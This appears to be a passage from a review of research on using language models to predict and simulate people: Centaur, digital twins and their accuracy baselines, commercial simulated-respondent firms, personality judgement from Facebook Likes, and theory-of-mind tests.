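The repeating model scores well only because it is given the player's real choices. Each one corrects it before its next prediction, so a mistake lasts for one round. When a model generates a whole run, its own choices replace the person's in the transcript, and an odd choice early on can affect everything that follows. Even if a model has only a 2% chance per round of making a choice no person would make, it has about a 13% chance of completing 100 rounds without making one.

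Namazova's group had Centaur generate whole runs on a slot-machine task like this one. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice, but its own runs adapted less to the change than Llama's did, and in some of them it never switched machines. (The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning formula, not from people.)

They then compared Centaur with human data on the horizon task, which was part of its training. Participants choose between two machines, either once or six times. When they have six choices, people more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's next choice about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this effect when it did the task itself. They also used a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which participants have to discover a hidden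 rule that changes without warning. There, the specialised model was better than Centaur even at predicting the next choice, and Centaur made far more errors than people do when it took the test itself.

These findings partly contradict those of Binz's group, who also had Centaur generate runs of the horizon task and reported success. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with similar amounts of exploration. The two groups measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Namazova's group tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the rounds went by, and a model can match people's average score without matching that pattern. It is harder to explain why only one group found human-like exploration. Anyone planning to use Centaur to try out a new experiment should at least check its complete runs against human ones from a similar experiment, because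 the next-choice score is a poor guide to how well they match.

### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

Binz and a larger group of collaborators have since built Psych-201, which contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses this dataset to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants and reasoning models that developers make from them by post-training. They tested three open-weight families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), again measuring the probability each model gave to people's real responses.

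The base model won almost every comparison. The differences are small, at 0.11 standard deviations on average for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, where the group compared successive generations, the gap has grown:

| Generation | Average gap between base model and instruction-trained version |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
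| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so more capable models aren't necessarily worse at it. Post-training rewards a model for correct and helpful answers, and participants in experiments are often wrong. This would explain why the gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks. Post-trained models also tend to put too much probability on one answer, which negative log-likelihood penalizes. That can't be the whole reason, because their most probable answer also matched participants' choices less often.

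Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict people's decisions. In multi-round games such as bargaining, where people respond to how the other player has treated them, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But post-trained models predicted better about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the multi-round games. Shapira and colleagues think post-training pulls predictions towards what a sensible person ought to do, which is a good guide to simple choices but a poor guide to how someone will respond to an insulting offer.

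Shapira and colleagues' lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that base models do better in every domain, but the two papers score models differently. For lotteries and single-round games, Shapira and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's probabilities and the share of people who chose each option. A model that is far too confident can still rank the lotteries correctly, so it can score well on correlation but badly on negative log-likelihood. A researcher who only needs to know which of several gambles will be most popular may therefore do just as well with an ordinary chatbot, but a base model is the better choice for simulating a long negotiation.

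Binz and colleagues also tested whether a model predicts people better if it knows who they are. Before each transcript, they inserted a short interview giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age ought to help. The transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which may reveal most of what the details would add. But richer personas have also disappointed in predicting survey answers, where a model often has no earlier choices to use, so this can't be the full explanation for personas in general.

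The same paper contains the best evidence so far against the suspicion that Centaur merely learned the quirks of its training data. On new tasks from Psych-201, Centaur predicted people better than a model without its fine-tuning, by 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10). Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gain, which is about twice the size of the drop that post-training usually causes. Further training can evidently make a model more like people if it is trained on human behaviour.

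However, such training doesn't guarantee success on new tasks. All fourteen smaller models that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned on Psych-101 beat the best ordinary base model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 new ones. This was a harsh comparison for the smallest, which had to beat a model with 14 billion parameters, but it still suggests that success on Psych-101 is a poor guide to success elsewhere. Both results also involve predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier ones, so they don't answer Namazova and colleagues' objection about whole runs.

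### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues also object that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation," and cognitive scientists want explanations. This objection would apply however accurate Centaur's predictions became. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock without showing how the analogue clock's cogs work.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of the mind must rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it, so its success doesn't tell us why human memory works the way it does. They also point out that Centaur reads a written version of each experiment, while many of the original participants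 looked at images or had to react quickly. Nobody had tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions.

Other LLMs can match some of Centaur's results without its training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave several of them a description of the spaceship task to consult, and some then fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Binz's group had also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting brain scans, but Da Pelo and colleagues obtained high agreement with brain scans from models without that training. Systems that work in different ways can give the same answers, so neither kind of match shows that Centaur arrives at its answers as people do.

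Binz's group claim less than some of this criticism implies. According to Orr and colleagues, the group called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an early draft, but toned this down in the published paper. The published paper treats turning Centaur into a theory as future work. A simulator can also be useful without explaining anything. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is valuable to chemists although it doesn't model how proteins fold. They object that Centaur is not yet reliable enough to play the same role in psychology.

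Accurate predictions can still help people find explanations, by showing them where a theory fails. Binz's group tried this on an experiment in which participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

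The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a formula that weighs the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability. It fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and unlike Centaur, it is short enough for a psychologist to read and test. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models this way too, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. They consider such estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

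## Simulating particular people

Centaur predicts someone's next choice from the choices they have just made in the same task. Companies and campaigns often want to predict something harder, such as whether a customer would buy a product that doesn't exist yet, and they have no earlier choices of that kind to use. If they have other information about the person, they can give it to an LLM and tell it to answer as that person would. Researchers call an LLM used this way a digital twin.

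Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story, family and views on current issues, using a script from an earlier sociological project. The participants then completed surveys and experiments, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To question a twin, the researchers put the person's whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into GPT-4o's prompt along with the survey question.

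### The 85% figure

The AI twins matched 68.85% of the answers that the people they simulated gave to the General Social Survey, so they got almost a third wrong. When those people retook the survey, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The often-repeated 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

The ratio still needs a baseline. Park's group reported one in a revised version of November 2026, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 took the place of GPT-4o:

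| Prediction | GSS answers matched | Ratio to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Always guessing the most popular answer therefore gives a ratio of 0.75. Twins based on interviews close half the gap between that baseline and the retest ceiling, and adding survey answers closes two-thirds of it. This is a real achievement and the strongest evidence so far that an LLM can learn something about a particular person's opinions. In a sample of 200 participants, twins given only demographic details matched 61% of answers, hardly more than guessing the most common answer does.

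The interview twins' score rose only from 68.85% to 69.4% after two years of progress in LLMs. This somewhat understates the improvement, because the revised test leaves out 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview. Of the remaining questions, the interviews state the answer to about one in ten and give a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the LLM can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, but the twins will probably be less accurate on questions unrelated to the interview.

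The interviews didn't improve predictions in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 whatever information Park and colleagues gave them. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The twins' choices were too close to those that earn the player the most money. Knowing how people describe themselves evidently helps less in predicting their behavior than in predicting their answers to questions.

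Three members of the group are cofounders of Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### The Columbia megastudy

Park's interviews are private, so outsiders can't rerun the test on them. Toubia, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University built a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Twins given these answers in their prompts scored 72% on withheld questions, or 88% of the retest ceiling, which sounds similar to Park's result.

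Peng, Gui and colleagues then gave the same twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the original participants back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone is to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. 1,784 people took part, and their twins, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

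Accuracy here means how close a twin's answer is to the person's, not the share of answers it gets right. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers to a question track the differences between people.

| What the LLM knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
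| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and those given 14 demographic facts is small enough to be chance. When people from the same panel answered some of the Twin-2K-500 questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.82. Nobody asked them the megastudy's questions twice, but if the ceiling on accuracy there is similar, an LLM given no information about the person covers more than half of the distance from random answers to that ceiling, and adding all the information about the person covers another 7% of it.

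The extra answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, since twins can put people in the right order and still be off by as much as before. On a question about feeling a lack of control, for instance, Peng and colleagues found that the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

An average correlation of 0.2 is weak, but the twins achieve it on questions that nobody has answered yet. Peng's group estimate that standard machine learning would need data from about 180 participants to match it. A charity with detailed records on its donors could use twins to decide whom to approach first about a new campaign, and do somewhat better than by picking at random. The twins replace far fewer participants when the goal is to estimate the average answer to a question. Their averages differed from the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations,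 which the group calculate is about as imprecise as asking ten people.

The megastudy also suggests that tests on famous experiments overstate the twins' accuracy. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the well-known experiment.

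### Three parts of an answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how the same twins can reach 88% of the retest ceiling yet hardly tell people apart. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question (the item mean), the person's stable deviation from that average, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

Suppose Mia, Omar and Tess rate on a scale from 0 to 100 how much they support recycling and how willing they are to eat insects, then do so again a month later.

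| | Recycling, first | Recycling, second | Insects, first | Insects, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 80 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Omar | 90 | 90 | 15 | 5 |
| Tess | 70 | 80 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Mia's first rating for insects is 30. The item mean is 20. Her own two ratings average 35, so her stable deviation is +15, and on the first occasion she was 5 below her usual level, so the noise is −5. The parts add up: 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. (Two ratings are too few to separate stable opinion from noise in a real person. Ahn's group estimated the shares statistically from thousands of people and dozens of questions.)

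The stable deviation itself has two parts. Mia is 5 points below average on recycling and 15 above it on insects, so across both questions she answers an average of 5 points higher than other people. Ahn's group calls this the person signal. The other 10 points of her deviation on insects are specific to that question, and the group calls this the person-by-item signal.

A predictor with no information about these people could answer 80 for recycling and 20 for insects every time. It would be off by less than 7 points on average in the first round. Its correlation with all six first-round ratings would be 0.97, because everyone prefers recycling to eating insects. But a company that wants to sell cricket flour couldn't use it to decide which of the three to approach, because it gives them all the same number on the insect question.

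This is why correlations across questions look high while correlations across people are low. Peng's group computed a correlation across people for each question. They point out that Park's 2024 paper computed one across questions for each person and got much higher numbers. A correlation across questions depends mostly on predicting which statements are popular, which LLMs do well. In the megastudy, the average human answer and the average twin answer correlated at 0.77 across 133 questions.

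To measure what a twin knows about the individual, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's. They then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations to get the share of the variation in people's deviations that the twins explained. They did this for four public datasets, and also compared the twins' accuracy with that of the item mean:

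| Dataset | Twins' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments from SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the twins in every comparison. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy in the group's reconstruction of the original test, while the twins reached 89.0%. A score close to retest accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a twin captures anything about the particular person it simulates. The evidence for Park's interview twins is stronger, since they clearly beat the most common answer.

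The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins as a practical tool, because computing the item mean requires other people's answers to the same question, and someone with a new question doesn't have them. But it is a fair test of whether the twins simulate particular people, which should mean capturing more about a person than what everyone else thinks. The twins do capture a little more. When Ahn's group matched each megastudy participant with the predictions for somebody else, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

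Most of what the twins miss is stable variation rather than noise. Only Twin-2K-500 has repeated answers, and there 61.2% of the variation in deviations is stable. A perfect predictor could explain all of that share, but the twins explained only 5.3% of the variation. Of the 61.2%, 54.8 points are person-by-item signal, which is how people feel about particular things, and 6.4 points are person signal, which is a general tendency to give high or low ratings. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

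Few other researchers had checked for this. Of 52 papers that applied predictions from simulated people, Ahn's group found six that compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported the item mean as a baseline.

### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

A persona describes someone in general, so it helps only with questions related to what it contains. Mia's age, politics and personality scores are of little use for predicting her interest in eating insects. In Twin-2K-500, the twins did far better on ten questions about support for policies, where they recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variation in deviations. On 29 other questions the figure was 0.4%, although people's answers to these were nearly as stable. Political attitudes are correlated with party and ideology, which most personas mention. This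 may also be why the election survey has the highest figure of the four datasets, even though its predictions came from GPT-3, by far the oldest of the models.

More detail about the person helped only slightly in the megastudy. The share of deviations explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. On Psych-201, where models could already see a participant's earlier choices, personal details made practically no difference.

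Given the same full record, the newer models in the megastudy, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2% to 3.4% of deviations, less than the older GPT-4.1. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so a current model might predict more from the same answers. A large improvement is unlikely, though, because Park's interview twins improved very little between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

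Part of the problem is that the LLMs don't fully use the information they are given. Ahn's group trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to predict answers to each question from the records behind the personas, using other participants' answers as training data. It explained 9.0% of deviations in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the LLMs. The regression had an advantage because it could learn from those answers which of the 500 earlier questions matter for the new one, while the LLMs had to infer this without them. Still, its results show that the records contain more information about people's opinions than the twins' answers reflect. Even the regression left most of the stable variation unexplained.

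Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the person-by-item signal that models recovered in both datasets where Ahn's group could compare a model before and after. The signal fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation in deviations in the megastudy, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in Twin-2K-500. Results from SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments, suggest why. An LLM fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments explained 7.6% of deviations in those, but only 0.7% in the 40 it had not seen, less than a similar LLM without fine-tuning. It had apparently learned how people respond to particular questions, which didn't help it predict their responses to others.

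### Too little variety

Simulated people resemble one another more than real people do. In the megastudy, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. Ahn's group reported that the predictions' standard deviation was typically 63% of the human one in the megastudy, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. Only GPT-3's predictions for the election survey varied about as much as people's answers.

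Anyone who uses twins as a substitute for a survey will therefore underestimate how many people hold unusual views. If a tenth of customers would hate a new design, the simulation may contain hardly any of them. The Pew Research Center tested such surveys with digital twins, and Smith reports that they made some opinions look nearly universal. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, adds that the estimates were especially poor for Republicans and Black adults. (GPT-4 had been slightly more accurate than average for Republicans in the Stanford study of treatment effects. The two findings are compatible, because an error that shifts a group's answers equally in both conditions of an experiment cancels out.)

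For predicting individuals, however, the twins vary too much. A forecaster who knows little about each person should stay close to the average, since bold guesses based on weak information are usually wrong. If people's deviations have a standard deviation of 1, and a twin's predicted deviations have a standard deviation of s and correlate at r with the real ones, the twin's average squared error is

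1 + s² − 2rs.

Always predicting the average gives an error of 1, so the twin does better only if s is less than 2r, and does best when s equals r. In the megastudy, r was about 0.21 and s about 0.63, which gives an error of 1.13. That is 13% worse than always predicting the average, even if the twin's answers are right on average. Shrinking the twin's deviations from the average to a third of their size would lower its error to 0.96, slightly better than always predicting the average.

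A simulated survey therefore needs s to be 1, so that its answers vary as much as people's do, while the best guess about each person needs s to be as small as r. A twin can meet both requirements only if it predicts people almost perfectly. For example, fine-tuning a model in the megastudy raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at telling people apart. Its average answers also became less accurate, missing the human averages by 20 points out of 100, up from 9.

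As in Li and Ji's climate experiment, real people were less consistent from one question to the next than simulated ones. Park and colleagues found that people's answers to pairs of GSS questions correlated at 0.12 on average, while the answers of simulated twins given only demographic details correlated at 0.36. Attitudes correlated with ideology at 0.26 among people and 0.57 among those twins. A simulated public of this kind contains too few conservatives who favour a liberal policy, or liberals who favour a conservative one, so it would mislead a campaign looking for voters it could win over.

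Richer data reduced these distortions by about half. With both interviews and surveys, the correlation between questions fell to 0.21 and the correlation with ideology to 0.38, while the spread rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. Peng's group had found that the Columbia twins were closer to an LLM with no personal information than to their own humans. Park's full twins were closer to their humans, agreeing with them on 73% of answers and with a generic LLM on 64%. The purely demographic twins agreed with their humans on 61% and with the generic LLM on 75%.

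The two groups' results probably differ more because of the questions than because of the interviews. Park's full twins predicted a person's GSS answers using data that included their other GSS answers, and many GSS questions concern related attitudes. The Columbia twins had to predict reactions to new studies on topics as different as storytelling, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Filling in missing survey answers is closer to Park's case, while testing a new idea is closer to Columbia's.

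### Calibrating twins on human answers

Defenders of digital twins can reply that researchers can train a model for the task instead of only prompting it. A researcher can put a question to some people, train the model until it predicts their answers well, and then use it to predict the rest. In the 2026 version of their study, Park's group fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on some participants' answers and had it predict other participants' answers from their interviews and surveys. It matched 75.2% of GSS answers, against 72.8% for the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 without this training. The fine-tuned model closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the retest ceiling.

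The training also made the simulated population more realistic. Across eight measures of distortion, including those for variety and ideology, the fine-tuned model was typically 69% closer to the human values than demographic twins were, while the full twins on Claude Opus 5.5 were 54% closer. A version that Park's group trained with demographic details alone improved by only 28%, so the interviews and surveys were worth collecting. Participants received $60 in total for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, a reasonable price for a panel that a company will question many times.

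On the money games, fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.29 to 0.24, close to the 0.21 by which people's own choices differ when they repeat the games. But the model did this by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. This can produce a lower error than predicting the average choice, because the median (the middle choice when all are ranked) minimizes average error, and many people in games like these make the same choice, such as an equal split. A buyer who saw only the error would think the model had learned to predict individuals.

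Calibration thus works best for questions that some people have already answered, which fits the SocSci210 results, but it can fail even then. The model whose recovery of the person-by-item signal fell to 0.5% was a version of GPT-4.1-mini that Toubia's group had lightly fine-tuned on 500 people from Twin-2K-500. That may have been too little training, but the failure is a reason to test a calibrated twin on people it wasn't trained on before trusting it.

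Once a company has several hundred human answers to a question, it can also fit an ordinary regression that predicts the answers from its customer records, as Ahn's group did. The case for an LLM is strongest when the records are text that a regression can't easily use, such as interview transcripts. To estimate an average, the company can use the same human answers for prediction-powered inference.

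### Simulated respondents as a product

Investors are already funding companies that simulate people, though these questions remain unsettled. *AI模拟赛道升温* (虎嗅网, 2026), a September 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put Simile's value at $2 billion and Aaru's at nearly $1 billion. Simile builds its twins from in-depth interviews, much as Park's group did, and has made 400,000 of them for the pharmacy chain CVS to study how to get patients to take their medicine as prescribed. Aaru builds simulated populations from public and licensed data, which is faster. Its clients include McDonald's.

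How useful the twins are to CVS depends on what it does with them. The evidence on ranking treatments is encouraging if CVS wants to know which of several reminders works best on average. Deciding which patients need a phone call would require predicting each patient's behaviour, and the interviews in Park's study did not improve predictions of behaviour. A natural baseline for those predictions would be the pharmacy's own records of who collected their last prescription.

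Survey firms have also tested simulated respondents, although they have a commercial interest in the results. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments for Verasight, a company that surveys real people. The simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Larger models and more data didn't help.

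One would expect that pattern from a model that has learned the average answers to familiar questions. Trump's approval rating appears in the news every week, so an LLM can get close to it without simulating anyone. Clients pay for simulations to get answers that no one has published, and Morris and colleagues found the largest errors on those questions.

The computer scientist Ben Recht raises a more basic question about simulated polls in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), which distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. Recht argues that forecasting an election without talking to voters is fine because the forecast concerns a count of ballots. Once the votes are in, anyone can check a simulation against them. But a company that simulates customers' opinions of a new product without ever asking any customers has nothing to check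 the simulation against, and can go on using a bad one for years.

Prolific reports that Olivier Toubia, who led the work on Twin-2K-500, advises companies to test digital twins in their own use case before deploying them. Prolific supplies human participants, so it benefits from such advice. A test in which a few hundred customers answer the same questions as their twins is enough to compare the twins' accuracy with that of guessing the average answer to each question, and to check whether the twins' answers reflect differences between customers.

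## Judging personality and what others believe

Claims that machines understand people better than people do are older than digital twins. In 2015, psychologists reported that software could judge someone's personality more accurately than their friends could. In 2023, researchers reported that LLMs had theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Both claims bear on how well AI can predict people, because knowing someone's traits or beliefs should help predict what they will do.

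### Personality from Facebook Likes

The 2015 claim comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. The study used data from 86,220 Facebook users who had taken a 100-question personality test and shared their Likes, the pages and products they had clicked to approve. The test covers the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model learned from these data which Likes go with which traits. For example, liking Salvador Dalí or meditation went with high openness.

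Participants could also invite friends and relatives to describe them on a ten-question version of the test. The researchers had one judge for 17,622 participants and two for 14,410. The model's judgements correlated with the participants' own test results at 0.56, and the friends' at 0.49. *Facebook's Infection*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that the model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, typically enough for the model to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

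The comparison favours the computer, because the model had learned from thousands of other people's self-ratings and the friends had not. If someone wrongly thinks of themselves as calm, a friend who knows better is scored as less accurate. The researchers partly answer this by showing that judgements from Likes also predicted things like substance use and physical health better than the friends' judgements did, and in some cases better than the self-ratings. The shorter questionnaire doesn't seem to have reduced the friends' accuracy much, since they were about as accurate as human judges in decades of earlier research.

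For any one person, though, the computer's lead is small, and neither its judgement nor a friend's is very reliable. Squaring the correlations shows that Likes account for 31% of the variation in self-ratings, and friends' judgements for 24%. Suppose a test scores extraversion like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Guessing 100 for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points. Using a friend's description reduces the error to 13.1 points, and using Likes reduces it to 12.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, Likes place 69% of people on the correct side of the average and friends' descriptions place 66% there, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

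### Political micro-targeting

Findings like these made it plausible that a campaign could choose adverts to suit each voter's personality. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, promoted itself as able to do this, and became notorious for using data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles.

Inaccurate personality judgements limit what such a campaign can do. If it sends a frightening advert to everyone a model rates above average in neuroticism, and the model is as accurate as the one from 2015, about 31% of the recipients will actually be below average. Even perfect judgements are useful only if people with different personalities respond to different adverts. Political views are easier to infer. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes an earlier study of 58,000 Facebook users in which Likes predicted political attitudes correctly in more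 than 80% of cases, but correlated with the Big Five traits at only 0.29 to 0.43.

Later tests of targeting gave mixed results. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported that product adverts matched to people's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Critics replied that Facebook's software had decided which users saw each advert, so the groups might have differed in other ways. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran a randomised experiment in which GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to someone's demographics and politics shifted opinion by 4.8 points on average and untailored ones by 6.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't test messages tailored to personality scores, so it doesn't rule out Cambridge Analytica's approach. But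 it suggests that a campaign with one good message may gain little from knowing more about each voter.

### LLMs as judges of personality

The 2015 model needed tens of thousands of completed personality tests before it could judge anybody. An LLM can estimate people's traits from their writing without such training, which makes judging personality much easier but so far not more accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged people from their Facebook posts. Their estimates correlated with self-ratings at 0.29 to 0.33, and GPT-4 did better. In another study it cites, ChatGPT's estimates from written text correlated with self-ratings at about 0.25 to 0.40, and its stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether it was right.

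Conversation can reveal more, depending on its purpose. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which correlations averaged 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot was trying to assess the user, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Correlations for Chinese counselling sessions were between 0.3 and 0.5. Another study in the review found almost no correlation except for agreeableness, at 0.25. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) notes that most earlier evaluations used synthetic text or labels from crowd workers, which may not show how well LLMs handle real people's speech.

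The table converts the correlations into the same terms as before, again assuming bell-shaped scores.

| Judge | Correlation with self-rating | Variation accounted for | People on the correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Likes | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Friends | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Chatbot, after a conversation meant to assess the user | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4, from Facebook posts | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |

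These LLMs are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But Park's interview twins gained little from two years of progress in LLMs, which suggests that accuracy is often limited more by what people reveal about themselves than by the LLM. If the 90% accuracy that millionways claims for Thorsten-4 meant putting 90% of people on the correct side of the average for a trait, it would require a correlation of about 0.95 between predicted and actual scores.

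### False-belief tests

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories in which someone believes something untrue. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble when she returns? The answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know it was moved. A young child who says "the box" is reporting where the marble is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

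Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook study, gave such stories to LLMs. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, about the level of a nine-year-old. For a stricter test, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 tasks that the models couldn't have memorised because they were new. GPT-4 did as well on these as a child of six or seven.

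The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that language models could fail when the stories were changed slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of his examples. A person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 got the person's belief wrong. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go without taking account of what the person could see.

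*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, using both published and new items. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs, where both made almost no mistakes, and did better than people at understanding irony, hints and stories about misdirection. The GPT models again did poorly on stories with changes like Ullman's, but 757 human participants also failed on half of the changed stories. Since people fail some of these stories too, failing them doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

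GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. This was excessive caution, because when Strachan's group asked which was more likely, GPT-4 always answered correctly that she didn't know. Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, beat people on this test, but the correct answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge was always "no", and follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 was simply inclined to assume the speaker didn't know.

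### From belief to behaviour

To predict people, a model has to recognise when someone is unaware of something and work out what they will do as a result. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

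Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, including several that Gu's group added after the first version of the paper.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
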